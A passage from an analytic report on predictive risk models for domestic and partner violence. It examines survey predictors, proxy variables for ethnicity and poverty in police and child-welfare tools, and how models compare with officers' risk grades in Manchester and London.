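The poorest women reported this violence three times as often as the richest, but an AUC of 0.60 is not far from guessing. About 71 per cent of the victims lived outside the poorest fifth of households, and about 91 per cent of the women in that fifth reported no such violence. A threefold difference between groups can matter a great deal to a government deciding where to spend money, even if it is of little use for predicting whether a particular woman has experienced violence.

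Household wealth is also a poor measure of what a victim can spend. The Indian survey calculates it from possessions such as a refrigerator, regardless of who controls them. *Using Machine Learning prediction to create 15 question IPV measurement tool* (Shashidhara, Mamidi and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of married women in rural Maharashtra, in which women who had lost joint control of their husband's income were at greater risk than women who had never had it. Losing that control would not change the household's recorded income.

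Employment poses a further problem because abuse can cause unemployment. A controlling man may stop his partner from working, and injuries or harassment may cost her a job. *Cognitive–Affective Risk Factors of Female Intimate Partner Violence Victimization* (Sójta, Margulska and colleagues, 2023) compared 48 Polish women who had survived partner violence with 48 who had never experienced it. Unemployment helped predict which group a woman belonged to. But the researchers recorded employment after the violence, when every woman in the first group had left her partner, so the result cannot show whether the unemployment or the violence came first.

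A police force would need dated employment records from before the abuse began to avoid this uncertainty. Tax and benefits authorities hold such records, but the start of the abuse is usually unknown, and the first police report may come years later.

### Marriage and separation

Separation lowers the risk score in Turner and colleagues' English model, while Shashidhara and colleagues found marital separation among the better predictors that a woman in India had experienced violence. Both results can be right because the models predict different things. The Indian model identifies women who have already experienced violence, some of whom will have separated because of it. The English model predicts later violence in couples who have already come to police attention, and a former partner may have moved away and have fewer opportunities for violence.

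If a couple who are still together have a 4 per cent risk of serious harm, an otherwise identical couple who have separated have a risk of about 3 per cent.

Reading this as evidence that leaving is safe would be dangerous. The relationship field distinguishes current from former partners but doesn't record when they separated, so a woman who left last week gets the same reduction in her score as one who left five years ago. If risk is highest just after separation, the model scores the woman who has just left too low when she is in most danger. Bethany Fields, whose case featured in the dispute over DASH, was killed by a former boyfriend. Anyone building a model with this field should check the entries against officers' notes and try to add the date of separation.

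Legal marital status is a different variable, and the police model does not use it. In Sójta and colleagues' sample, being in an informal relationship was associated with having experienced violence, and unmarried women also had a higher rate in the hospital data from Boston. Neither finding supports the idea that marriage itself protects anyone, since unmarried women are on average younger and often poorer, and a divorced woman may be single because of the abuse.

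### Age and education

Age is easy to record and cannot be a result of abuse. *Risk and protective factors for incidents of intimate partner violence* (2026) followed 54,667 serving members of the US armed forces who had completed a survey. The military's family programme later recorded 501 of them, just under 1 per cent, as having emotionally or physically abused a partner. The odds of such a record were 36 per cent lower for each standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of additional age, and 45 per cent lower for each standard deviation of additional education.

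These are among the more useful results on personal circumstances because the survey came before the recorded incidents, and everyone in the sample had a job, so unemployment cannot explain the difference. But neither figure is adjusted for the other, and older people have had more time to gain qualifications. The study also counts only abuse that reached the programme, so it would miss incidents that senior or better-educated personnel kept private.

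Age was much less useful elsewhere. The Indian women who reported recent sexual violence were 32.9 years old on average, compared with 33.1 for all the women. In the English police model, neither the abuser's age nor the age gap between the couple had a weight above 0.1. Young men who commit serious violence often have recent charges, so age may add little to a model that already includes those charges.

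Education appears protective in several surveys, though the reason is unclear. It can give a woman her own income and a way to leave, but educated women also tend to live in wealthier households, which may explain part of the association. A woman's education relative to her husband's may also matter. Shashidhara and colleagues cite studies in which women with more education than their husbands were more likely to be victims, a pattern that a model using only the woman's schooling would not capture.

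### What survey models predict

Several survey models have much better headline results than these individual variables would suggest. Most of the difference comes from other inputs, or from how the researchers set up the test.

In *A comparative study of machine learning algorithms for predicting domestic violence vulnerability*, Rahman, Khan and colleagues (2023) reached 82 per cent accuracy with data on 1,907 women in Liberia. Most of their inputs were demographic or economic, such as region, wealth, religion, education and occupation. But they also included whether the woman had suffered emotional violence, which several of the algorithms ranked among the most important inputs. A woman who tells an interviewer that her partner humiliates or threatens her has already disclosed abuse, so the model would be of little help in finding women who haven't told anyone.

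The Liberian study also measured whether a woman had ever experienced domestic violence. Its model therefore classifies past experience from answers given in the same interview, and its 82 per cent accuracy does not measure how well it would predict future abuse. Some inputs may be effects of the violence, and the paper lists job loss among the effects of domestic violence in one Liberian community. The test set was a fifth of the sample, or about 380 women, so the best algorithm's one-point lead over the runner-up could easily be due to chance.

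In India, Shashidhara and colleagues wanted a short list of questions that health workers could ask without putting women at risk or inviting dishonest answers. They predicted physical violence by a husband, which about 30 per cent of women reported. The best 15 questions had a true positive rate of 74 per cent. Many were about the husband's drinking or his control over his wife, such as whether he limited her visits to her family. When the researchers removed 19 sensitive items and chose 15 questions from the rest, the true positive rate fell to 63 per cent.

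The replacements included education, household wealth, ownership of a pressure cooker and local temperature. Average temperatures in the winter months ranked surprisingly high in the full model. Shashidhara and colleagues cite research linking heatwaves with partner violence, but January temperature is more likely a proxy for the region of India where a woman lives.

The gap of 8 to 10 percentage points remained even with 300 inputs, so background information could not replace direct questions about the relationship in this survey. To judge the tool, readers also need its false positive rate alongside the 63 per cent.

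McDougal and colleagues found a similar result when they studied sexual violence in marriage. They turned the survey into 5,549 inputs per woman and reached an AUC of 0.85. They then removed the questions one theme at a time, refitting the model each time. Without the questions about other violence, the AUC dropped to between 0.75 and 0.78, and it stayed in that range when they also removed substance abuse, sexual behaviour and sociodemographic details such as wealth and education. The remaining questions covered subjects like diet, television and obstacles to health care, which vary with wealth, so removing a field called "wealth" from a large dataset removes only part of the information about wealth.

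#### Equal numbers of victims and non-victims

The most striking result for demographics comes from the Polish study, where a model using age, place of residence, marital status and employment classified 81.3 per cent of the women correctly. But half of the sample were victims, and the researchers had matched the two groups on age. They recruited the victims through support organisations and the others largely through social media and parenting websites. About 88 per cent of the comparison group had higher education, compared with about 23 per cent of the victims. Much of the model's accuracy may therefore reflect how the women were recruited. The researchers also measured accuracy on the same 96 women they had used to fit the model.

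Even if the result were sound, it would not carry over to ordinary screening. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 women, of whom 500 are being abused, and the model correctly classifies 81.3 per cent of both the abused women and the others. It finds about 407 victims and wrongly flags about 1,777 other women, so fewer than one flag in five is correct. In the balanced sample, more than four flags in five would be correct at the same error rates.

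#### The German Lizzy tool

*Beyond physical violence* (2026) describes *Lizzy*, a six-question tool for women in Germany. It predicts later violence, so it avoids the main weakness of the Liberian and Indian models. A survey company questioned 3,878 women in July 2023, and 1,400 of them reported some form of partner abuse in the previous year. Three months later, 1,065 of these women answered a second survey, and 232 reported physical violence since the first. Logistic regression predicted this violence with an AUC of 0.85.

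Lizzy scores well above the 0.748 of the English police model, but it contains no demographic inputs. Its questions cover whether a partner has thrown something at the woman, pushed or grabbed her, threatened to harm someone close to her, forced her to spend money, sent her threats, or checked her emails or call history. The researchers considered background characteristics but discarded those recorded as categories because their links with later violence were too weak. The three questions about money, messages and surveillance reached an AUC of 0.78 on their own.

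This is good evidence that details of control and recent abuse predict further violence. How Lizzy would perform in a police station is less clear. The women answered anonymously online, where they had less to fear from disclosure, and the outcome included acts as common as pushing. About 22 per cent of the women in the second survey had the outcome, compared with 3.6 per cent in the English partner cases, and for that reason alone a flag from Lizzy is far more likely to be correct than a flag in the English cases. The researchers also seem to have ranked the questions using the whole sample before they tested the model, which would make the AUC somewhat too high.

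### Deciding whether a field earns its place

Fitting the model with and without a field shows what that field adds. The result depends on what else is in the model, so the order in which fields are tested matters.

1. **Check the date and meaning of the field.** The builder should know whether the value dates from before the period being predicted, and whether it could be a result of earlier abuse. A question that is itself about abuse is a legitimate input for predicting repeat violence, but it should not count as evidence that demographics can find hidden victims.
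2. **Start with a model that uses only the police history.** This is the standard that any personal or economic field has to beat.
3. **Add the field and test both versions on the same unseen cases.** Repeating this on many random splits of the data shows whether the gain is consistent. Across Turner and colleagues' 500 tests, the AUC for partner violence typically varied by about 0.004.
4. **Test related fields together as well as separately.** If deprivation and house prices carry the same information, removing either one will seem to cost nothing. Only removing both shows what they contribute.
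5. **Convert the gain into people.** The number of flagged cases should stay fixed, so that the result is the number of additional victims found with the same staff.
6. **Repeat the test with another outcome.** Hospital injuries or survey answers can show whether a field predicts violence or only calls to the police.

The DASH inputs added very little to Turner and colleagues' model. Removing 30 inputs (the 27 answers, the officer's grade and two checks of the victim's answers against police records) lowered the AUC for partner violence by 0.0001 and the true positive rate from 19.1 to 19.0 per cent. In 10,000 cases with 360 future victims, the model would find less than one additional victim by using them. This is a reason to leave the inputs out of the model, but not to stop doing the interview.

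Australian data give a less extreme case. Leung and Trimboli, in *Improving police risk assessment of intimate partner violence*, used 234,454 incidents from New South Wales to compare a model with 16 nationally recognised risk factors and one with only the 10 classed as high-risk. The AUC was 0.732 for the 16-factor model and 0.728 for the 10-factor model. Whether a gain of 0.004 justifies asking a frightened person six more questions at the scene is a matter of judgement, but police can at least make that judgement knowing the size of the gain.

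Before they see the results, the builders should set the smallest gain in prediction that would justify including a field, and set it higher for more intrusive fields. Age, sex and relationship type are already in the police file and can stay if they produce that gain. Using area figures requires no new questions, but it means judging people partly by their neighbours, so a force should keep the local incident count only if it also helps to predict harm measured outside police records. On the present evidence, deprivation and house prices would probably not add enough to be included.

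Individual income, employment and education records need the strongest justification, because the police would have to ask for them or obtain them from another authority. None of the studies here shows that they improve a model that already has a good police history. Collecting them could also harm the people the model is supposed to help, because some victims might not call the police if they learned that a call would open their finances to inspection. The model would then lack their police history as well as their income.

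## Finding variables that stand in for ethnicity, origin or poverty

A field can improve a model's accuracy by indicating which group someone belongs to. If the police record serious harm more often in one ethnic group, any field that correlates with ethnicity will help to predict those records, even if the field is unrelated to violence. Leaving ethnicity out of the model does not prevent this, because other fields can take its place.

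A proxy variable is an input that carries information about a protected characteristic (a trait on which the law forbids discrimination, such as ethnicity, sex or disability). It can reproduce discrimination even when the model leaves that characteristic out. The builder needs to check whether a field is linked to a group and why it predicts abuse, and can find out why by comparing people within the same group. If the field still separates higher from lower risk among people of the same ethnicity, it contains information about risk; otherwise, it predicted abuse only because it revealed ethnicity.

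Suppose there are 10,000 women in each of two groups, and the police record serious harm to 6 per cent of group A and 3 per cent of group B. Four in five women in group A live in Northside, and four in five in group B live in Southside. Half of the partners of women in group A have a recent criminal charge, compared with one in eight in group B.

| What the model knows | Harm in group A | Harm in group B | Harm in both groups together |
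|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in Northside | 6% | 3% | 5.4% |
| Lives in Southside | 6% | 3% | 3.6% |
| Partner recently charged | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Partner not recently charged | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The district predicts harm only because it indicates which group a woman belongs to. A model that uses the district scores a group B woman in Northside at 5.4 per cent, although the rate for women in her group is 3 per cent wherever they live. It scores a group A woman in Southside at 3.6 per cent, although the rate for her group is 6 per cent. Recent charges are also much more common in group A, but they predict harm equally well in both groups and, in this example, explain the whole difference in harm rates between the groups.

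Most fields partly predict harm within groups and partly stand in for group membership. If people flagged by a field have twice the rate of harm of others in their own group, but three times the rate when the groups are pooled, part of the field's apparent predictive value comes from its correlation with group membership.

A weakness of the within-group comparison is that it takes police records at face value. If officers charge men in group A but only warn men in group B for the same behaviour, a charge means something different in each group. A field that passes the comparison may still reflect unequal policing, so the builder also has to ask how the information got into the file.

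### Postcodes, charges, benefits and marriage

Of these four fields, postcode is the closest to a pure proxy because it describes where people live and nothing they have done. Hampshire and Thames Valley Police warn in their description of DARAT that including postcodes could lead the model to discriminate against groups concentrated in particular areas. The number of local domestic abuse incidents, which kept a noticeable weight in Turner and colleagues' model, is harder to classify. Testing it within each ethnic group would show whether it measures danger or mainly who lives in the area.

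Past charges probably predict abuse within every group, since men who have been violent before are more likely to be violent again. But some police records are better evidence than others. An assault charge usually begins with a victim's complaint, while a drugs record often begins with a search, so it depends on where officers look. The planned inputs for DARAT include earlier records as a suspect in drugs and weapons cases, and a person can be a suspect without being charged. Developers can separate violence from drugs, and charges from suspicions, then keep only the variables that improve the predictions.

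Benefit records mainly reveal poverty, which is not a protected characteristic in British equality law. They can also reveal disability, which is protected, because receiving a disability benefit strongly indicates that someone is disabled. If equally poor people have the same risk whether or not they claim a benefit, the benefit record is standing in for poverty.

Marital status can stand in for age or religion. In the Boston hospital data, the rate is higher among unmarried women, and comparing them with married women of the same age would show how much of the difference is due to age.

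### The regulator's advice to West Yorkshire Police

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, worked with West Yorkshire Police from March 2024 to July 2025 on a tool the force is developing to predict further domestic abuse. The ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2025), dated October of that year, describes what they did about proxies. The force had already identified postcodes as a problem and removed them before it gave data to the Cambridge Centre for Evidence Based Policing, which built the model. The ICO advised it to look for others as follows:

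1. **Measure correlations.** The force should look for any variable that is highly correlated with a protected characteristic, for example at 70 to 100 per cent.
2. **Look at outcomes.** It should check whether that variable explains some of the difference in outcomes between groups.
3. **Test removal.** It should find out whether the tool would become less accurate without the variable.
4. **Keep an index.** It should list the proxies it has identified as data not to use in decisions about individuals.

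The ICO also wanted the force's ethics panel to oversee this process when it reviewed the final list of inputs.

The index is a particularly good idea because it stops a later team from restoring a rejected field without knowing why it was left out. The advice is less clear about what a force should do when removing a proxy makes the tool less accurate. Read literally, the advice is to put every proxy in the index whatever the accuracy test finds, and the ICO gives no figure for how much accuracy a force should be willing to lose.

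### How weak proxies add up

Correlation measures how closely two variables follow a straight-line relationship. Ignoring direction, it runs from 0 for no such relationship to 1 for a perfect one, so the ICO's 70 per cent is a correlation of 0.7. In the example above, the correlation between district and group is 0.6. A police force that checked only variables with correlations above 0.7 would keep district, even though it is a pure proxy.

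The threshold is even less suitable for small minorities. Suppose 500 of 10,000 people belong to a minority, and all of them live in a few areas with 2,000 residents in total. Living there correlates at only 0.46 with belonging to the minority, because most residents are not members. Yet a field that records whether someone lives there still separates people with a one-in-four chance of belonging to the minority from people with no chance.

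Several weak proxies can also combine into a strong one. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one variable that the other accounts for. A field with a correlation of 0.4 with ethnicity accounts for 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. If four such fields are uncorrelated with each other, their shares do not overlap and can simply be added:

*combined correlation = √(0.16 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.16) = √0.64 = 0.8*

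Each field falls well below the ICO's example threshold, but the four together exceed it. If the two groups are the same size and the fields follow a bell curve within each group, any one field ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member about 73 per cent of the time, and all four together do so 97 per cent of the time.

Real fields usually carry some of the same information, which makes the combined correlation smaller than this. But models also tend to use many more than four fields, and the West Yorkshire tool was trained on more than 140.

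### Predicting ethnicity from all the inputs

A stronger test is to build a second model that predicts a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity, from all the abuse model's inputs. The builder trains it on some of the cases where ethnicity is known and tests it on the rest. An AUC near 0.5 means this model could not recover ethnicity from the inputs, while an AUC of 0.9 means the inputs still largely reveal ethnicity after the ethnicity field is deleted.

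The second model should be at least as flexible as the abuse model. Age and household size might each predict ethnicity poorly but predict it well together, which a simple correlation would miss. The builder should also test each ethnic group separately where numbers allow, because a field that identifies only one community can go unnoticed when all minorities are combined into one category. Removing related fields together from the second model shows which groups of fields it uses to predict ethnicity.

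The abuse model's inputs can contain information about ethnicity that the model does not use, so a high AUC does not prove that the model discriminates. To check whether the model uses that information, the builder can fit it twice, once with ethnicity and once without. If a field's weight shrinks towards zero when ethnicity is included, the field was standing in for ethnicity. In the example with two districts, including the group would reduce the district's weight to zero and leave the weight on recent charges unchanged.

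Checking for proxies requires ethnicity data, but the people who build a model may not have it. West Yorkshire Police did not share protected characteristics with the centre that built its model, and the ICO agreed that this respected the rule against using more personal data than necessary. Hampshire and Thames Valley Police take a workable approach. They leave personal characteristics out when building DARAT but plan to use them to examine its effect on different groups.

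Proxies are hard to detect for small or badly recorded groups. West Yorkshire's data were incomplete for some protected characteristics, and the ICO thought it "highly unlikely to be appropriate" for the force to collect more data about minorities to fill the gaps. A builder who cannot run the test for a group should report that group as untested, because a test on 40 cases can easily miss a proxy that a test on 4,000 could find.

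### Why deleting the characteristic is not enough

*Understanding the mechanism of racial bias in predictive risk models* (Dinh, 2021) describes an American model that scores newborns on their risk of entering foster care by age three. Its developers left out race because they found it did not improve overall predictions. They kept 459 other inputs, drawn from birth, child welfare, jail, court, homelessness service and juvenile probation records.

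This is weaker reassurance than it sounds, because race would add nothing either if it were irrelevant to foster care or if the other 459 inputs already revealed it. Testing how well those inputs predict race would have helped to distinguish the two explanations. Dinh points out that the developers gave no evidence on whether the model performed similarly for each racial group with and without race as an input.

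Deletion also does nothing about unequal reporting, which a model can still learn from the fields that remain.

It can be better to include the characteristic while fitting the model and neutralise it afterwards. The other weights then reflect differences within groups instead of standing in for the group. When the model scores a new case, it uses the same average value of the characteristic for everyone. In the example, a model that uses only district and group would give every woman 4.5 per cent, whereas a model that left out the group gave 5.4 per cent in Northside and 3.6 in Southside. This removes the proxy effect without using anyone's ethnicity to score them, though it can't correct charges or outcomes that mean different things in different groups. A force would also need a lawful basis for using the characteristic in training.

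### Foreign origin in the Basque Country

Since 2007, the Basque police, the Ertzaintza, have used a partner-violence scale that includes foreign origin itself as an item, rather than a proxy for it. Origin may in turn stand in for something else, such as a victim's isolation or financial dependence.

The scale's developers chose its 20 items by comparing 269 men whom police had classed as severely violent with 812 classed as less violent. Foreign men made up 35.7 per cent of the severe group and 25.9 per cent of the other, according to *Judging the algorithm* (Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos, 2022), an audit of the scale. These figures imply that about 31 per cent of the foreign men's cases were severe, compared with 22 per cent of the Spanish men's.

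That difference does not show that foreign men are more dangerous. Everyone in the sample had been reported to the police, and if immigrant women wait longer before reporting, their cases will look worse on average. Officers also decided which cases were severe. Even if the difference is real, predicting from foreign origin alone would give an AUC of only about 0.55.

Echeburúa, Amor and colleagues (2010), in *Escala de Predicción del Riesgo de Violencia Grave contra la pareja*, revised the scale using 450 cases from 2008. They gave each item one, two or three points depending on how strongly it correlated with the total of the other items. Foreign origin had a correlation of 0.000, the lowest of the 20 items. They kept it anyway because they thought the items made psychological sense together, and gave it one point out of a possible 48. A total below 10 means low risk, 10 to 23 moderate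 and 24 or more high.

Origin could predict violence even if it has zero correlation with the other items on the scale, and it would then be especially valuable because it would add new information. Echeburúa and colleagues themselves say that consistency between items matters less for a risk scale than for a psychological test. The correlation is therefore a poor reason to keep the item or to give it one point. To justify the item, the developers would have to show that it improves predictions of later violence.

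The point for foreign origin usually makes no difference, but it puts a case in a higher band if it raises the score from 9 to 10 or from 23 to 24. Ticking foreign origin can also add more than one point when officers leave questions blank, because the revised scale estimates the missing points from related answers. Foreign origin is grouped with two other one-point items, recent separation and untreated mental illness. If an officer ticks foreign origin and leaves one of the others blank, the group counts for two points, and if both are blank it counts for three. Blank answers were common, and the researchers excluded 1,412 incomplete forms to arrive at their 450 cases.

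It is unclear who counts as foreign. The user guide defines foreign origin as coming from, or being a national of, another country. But in AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country* (April 2023), a chief inspector said the question is about people whose culture is not Western, so a French person would not count. There seemed to be no list of countries, which leaves the choice to the officer. Used this way, the item is closer to a judgement about ethnicity or religion than a record of nationality. The 2008 data counted men from Portugal and other EU countries as foreign, so the published results may not apply to the item as officers use it.

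The published error rates are for the original scale, which gave every item one point and set the high-risk threshold at 10 out of 20. It identified 129 of the 269 severe cases, a true positive rate of 48 per cent, and flagged 151 of the 812 less severe cases, a false positive rate of about 19 per cent. These rates measure how well the scale separated severe from less severe violence that had already happened, in the same cases used to choose the items. Neither Echeburúa and colleagues' revision nor Valdivia and colleagues' audit gives error rates for the 48-point version or separate rates for foreign and Spanish couples.

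Missed cases are still a concern. In November 2026 a man killed his former partner in Bilbao after the Ertzaintza had graded her risk as "basic", the lowest of four levels, according to EITB's *La mujer asesinada en Bilbao fue calificada por la Ertzaintza de riesgo* (2026). EITB did not name the method behind the grade. One death also cannot establish an error rate, since the force was giving some form of protection to 6,917 women, according to Europa Press' *Ertzaintza registra 6.646 delitos de violencia contra la mujer* (2026).

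The police could easily measure the effect of the origin item by rescoring past cases without it and counting how many change level. There is a good case for dropping it. The scale already has a two-point item for a victim who is ill, alone or dependent on her partner, which directly covers some of the reasons why an immigrant woman might be at greater risk. Officers can also raise a case's level when they see a danger that the scale has missed, but they cannot lower it if the origin point has pushed it up.

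### Neighbourhood profiles in Durham

Durham Constabulary's Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) shows how a proxy can enter a model through purchased data, although it was not a domestic abuse model. HART predicted whether people under arrest would offend again within two years, and the force used it to help decide who could join a rehabilitation programme instead of facing prosecution. Most of its 34 inputs described criminal history, but two came from the person's address. One of those was Mosaic, a classification of neighbourhoods sold by the credit-checking company Experian.

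Mosaic was designed for marketing, and sorts households into types by likely income, habits and background. One type was called "Asian Heritage", which refers directly to ethnicity. In 2018, the campaign group Big Brother Watch drew attention to Durham's use of Mosaic. Durham stopped using the data after the criticism, and has since retired HART.

A correlation check could easily have missed this, because a neighbourhood type that covers a small part of the population may correlate only weakly with ethnicity overall, as in the example of the 500 minority residents. A ready-made profile also combines many sources that the police did not choose and may not be able to inspect. A force considering one should ask the supplier what went into it and test each category separately against ethnicity.

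### Families with more data in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff have used a model since 2016 to help decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) says the model's score estimates the chance that a judge will order the child removed from home within two years. The highest scores meet a threshold that the county calls "mandatory screen in", according to Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*.

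The model drew on a store of public records. In 2017 the store held more than 640 million records on about a million people, covering mental health, addiction treatment, jail, public benefits and schools (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2017). A family that pays for its own therapy or addiction treatment may not appear in these records. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) raises the possibility that the system disadvantages poor families and communities of colour because the government holds more data about them.

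This can happen even when two groups have the same problems. Suppose 10,000 families use public services and 10,000 use private ones. In each group, 1,000 families include a parent in addiction treatment, but the county can see only the publicly funded treatment. Courts remove a child from 5 per cent of families with a parent in treatment and from 1 per cent of the others, which makes 140 removals in each group.

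A model trained on these records would give a score of 5 per cent to the 1,000 families with a treatment record and about 1.2 per cent to the other 19,000. With a threshold of 3 per cent, it would flag 1,000 families who use public services and none who use private ones. The treatment record would pass a within-group test because it predicts removal among families who use public services, but the model would still be unfair because the data lack treatment records for families who use private services.

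Deleting the treatment field would give all 20,000 families a score of 1.4 per cent. That would treat the two groups equally, but the model could no longer identify any of the families at higher risk.

The county excluded public-benefits data, an obvious marker of poverty, from the second version of the model, described in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). But other public records can contain much of the same information, so a county that drops benefits data should still test whether the remaining inputs can predict who receives benefits. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) also reports criticism that the model combines scores across a household, which makes some families "risky by association" because of one member's record.

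Chile had a similar problem with a system that scored children's need for protection. An outside audit found that its variables measured poverty rather than safety, which led to excessive intervention in poor neighbourhoods. The ministry rejected the findings, according to *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024).

Police forces that add social services or benefits records to a domestic abuse model would face the same difficulty, because a wealthy abuser could look safe if his family had dealt with its problems privately.

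### When to keep a proxy

Removing a proxy can also harm the group it describes. Suppose the police record whether a victim needed an interpreter, which is a proxy for her origin. Among 10,000 women with similar police histories, 1,000 needed one. A survey finds that 8 per cent of the women who needed an interpreter later suffer serious harm, compared with 4 per cent of the others. Without the interpreter field, a model trained on the survey estimates every woman's risk at 4.4 per cent, so it flags nobody at a threshold of 6 per cent. With the field, it estimates the risk for women who needed an interpreter at 8 per cent and flags all 1,000 of them.

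The same field can have the opposite effect if the outcome comes from police records. If women who needed an interpreter report a quarter of the harm and other women report 60 per cent, the recorded rates would be 2 per cent for the first group and 2.4 per cent for the second. The model would then use the interpreter field to lower the first group's scores, even though those women are in more danger. A force therefore needs outcome data from outside its own records before it can argue that a proxy protects people.

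It should also look for a more direct question. Needing an interpreter might matter because a woman has no relatives nearby, or because her right to stay in the country depends on her husband. Asking about those circumstances would identify these women without treating everyone who speaks another language as at higher risk.

The consequences of a score also matter. The model for newborns that Dinh describes leads to offers of support, which families can refuse, so a score that is too high does limited damage. In Allegheny, a high score can lead to an investigation. A domestic abuse score may bring both help for the victim and restrictions on the suspect. The Basque origin item adds a point if either person is foreign, so an immigrant woman's background can raise her Spanish husband's risk grade.

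One answer is to use separate models. Hampshire and Thames Valley Police are developing one version of DARAT that scores the whole incident and another that scores only the suspect, without using the victim's details. A force could likewise include the interpreter field in a model used to decide who is offered support, but exclude it from any score used against a suspect. The force should then keep a list of the proxies it has retained alongside the index of excluded fields that the ICO recommends. The list should give the reason for keeping each proxy, the test results and the decisions in which staff may use it.

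## Testing the model against the officers and forms it would assist

Once the builders have chosen the inputs, the police need to know whether the model would find more future victims than officers already do. There are four tests, each harder to pass and more expensive than the last.

1. Test the model on cases it has not seen. The builders set aside part of the file before training. All the calls from one couple have to go on the same side of the split, or the test will partly reuse people from the training data.
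2. Test it on a later period. A random split mixes the years, so the model can use calls from 2018 to predict what happened in 2015. Training on older cases and testing on newer ones shows whether the predictions last.
3. Test it in another police force. Officers elsewhere may record calls, charges and suspects differently, and a model that depends on one force's habits will do worse there.
4. Try it on live cases. This can start with a shadow pilot, in which the model scores new cases but nobody acts on the scores. In a full trial officers see the scores, which is the only way to find out whether the model improves their decisions.

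The English results described here all come from the first test.

The model should be compared with present practice at every stage, because a police force that rejects it will keep using its officers and their forms. The comparison is fair only if both methods grade the same cases and predict the same outcome. They must also flag the same number of cases, because a force can provide safety plans for only a limited number of victims.

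### Officers and models in Greater Manchester

In *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases* (2020; journal version 2021), Grogger, Gupta and colleagues compared officers and models on 165,064 calls to Greater Manchester Police between April 2014 and July 2018. Each call involved a man and a woman who were or had been partners. The outcome was whether a later incident between the same two people, involving violence with injury or a sexual offence, was reported within a year.

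That outcome followed 11.8 per cent of calls, more than three times the base rate in Turner and colleagues' data. The rate is higher partly because the Manchester study counted every call, which gives more weight to couples who call often. The outcome followed 6.7 per cent of first calls but 28.8 per cent of eighth and later ones.

The researchers trained their models on 90 per cent of the couples and tested them on the rest, who had made 16,203 calls. Officers' grades were 82.3 per cent accurate in the test, but accuracy is a poor measure for a rare outcome, and predicting no repeat for anyone would have been 88.2 per cent accurate. Officers flagged 1,380 calls as high risk and found 215 of the 1,917 repeat attacks, slightly more than the roughly 163 that a random pick of 1,380 calls would have found. Their AUC of 0.515 was also slightly better than chance.

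Grogger and colleagues tried two methods, logistic regression and a random forest, which builds many simple flowcharts from random parts of the data and combines their predictions. They adjusted both to flag roughly as many calls as officers did. For each set of inputs, the table shows the result from whichever method found more attacks.

| Method | Calls flagged | Repeat attacks found, of 1,917 | Precision |
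|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 1,380 | about 163 | 11.8% |
| Officers' high-risk grade | 1,380 | 215 | 15.6% |
| Model using DASH answers and grade | 1,238 | 297 | 24.0% |
| Rule: seven or more earlier calls | about 1,420 | about 410 | 28.8% |
| Model using two-year police histories | 1,388 | 456 | 32.9% |
| Model using both | 1,339 | 483 | 36.1% |

The histories consist of 20 inputs, mostly counts of domestic abuse calls, crimes and violence in the previous two years for the couple, the perpetrator and the victim. Using them, the model found more than twice as many attacks as officers did, with almost the same number of flags. Adding the DASH answers and grade helped a little.

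Grogger and colleagues did not test the rule about earlier calls, so its result here is an estimate from the study's counts. The estimate suggests that the history model found only about 46 more attacks than an officer could find by looking at the number of earlier calls. A force that compares a model only with DASH could therefore pay for a complex system when a count of past calls would provide most of the gain.

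Both the rule and the model have little information when a couple first comes to police attention. About a quarter of the repeat attacks followed a first call, so better interviews may matter most at those calls.

### What "6.1 per cent" measures

The CEP brief of September 2025 says that machine learning using criminal histories can "cut the error rate to as low as 6.1 per cent" and that the models identified up to 1,234 repeat attacks that DASH had missed. Both figures match an early version of the Manchester analysis, in which the builders set the model to accept about 15 false alarms for every attack it missed.

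That model left 7,719 calls unflagged, and 468 of them (6.1 per cent) led to a repeat attack. This "error rate" therefore covers only unflagged calls. The rate was 11.5 per cent for officers and would be 11.8 per cent if nobody were flagged. Most readers would take "error rate" to mean the share of all calls the model got wrong, which was 46 per cent.

The model missed 468 attacks and officers missed 1,702, a difference of 1,234. But the model flagged 8,484 calls, 52 per cent of the total and six times as many as officers did. Flagging that many calls at random would have found about 1,004 attacks, 789 more than officers found, so only the remaining 445 of the 1,234 reflect better prediction.

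A model that flags half of all calls could still be useful as the first step of the two-step screening that CEP recommends. Grogger and colleagues suggest using it in the call centre to identify less urgent calls. They tried using the DASH answers for the second step, but that model flagged very few cases however heavily they penalised missed attacks. The two-step system would therefore need something better than DASH for its second step.

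### A homicide model for London

Another group of researchers used Metropolitan Police records from 2009 to 2019 to build a model of domestic homicide. The model is a super learner, which combines the predictions of ten simpler models. It identified 77.6 per cent of the homicides with a precision of 18.6 per cent, and its AUC was 0.71.

Unlike an ordinary caseload, the sample contained only the most serious offences, such as attempted murder, poisoning and intentional grievous bodily harm. Of the 2,500 cases, 237 were homicides, or about one in eleven. More importantly, the homicide was the recorded offence, not a later event. The model therefore learned to distinguish killings from other very serious attacks, which is a different task from predicting which living victims will be killed. The researchers accept that it would need retraining on cases that later became homicides before any force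 could use it.

The published rates imply that the model correctly flagged about 184 homicides and raised about 805 false alarms, a false positive rate of 36 per cent. The Metropolitan Police deal with roughly 91,000 domestic abuse offences and 25 domestic homicides a year. With the same error rates across that caseload, the model would flag about 19 of the 25 homicides and raise about 32,000 false alarms, so about one flag in 1,700 would be right. The model was intended only for the most serious cases, where more of its flags would be right, but probably still far fewer than one in eleven of those victims are later killed.

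The comparison with the force's own risk grades also didn't hold the number of flags equal. The model found nearly twice as many homicides at about the same precision, so it must have flagged nearly twice as many cases. Keeping precision steady while flagging more cases is an improvement, but the comparison doesn't show how many homicides each method would find with the same number of flags.

### When protection hides a correct prediction

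All these comparisons use the recorded outcome to measure the original danger, although police action may have changed that outcome. Suppose officers flag 1,000 women, 200 of whom would be attacked within a year without help. If protection prevents half of those attacks, the files will contain 100 correct flags and 900 apparent false alarms. The officers' precision will appear to be 10 per cent, although they were right about 20 per cent of the women.

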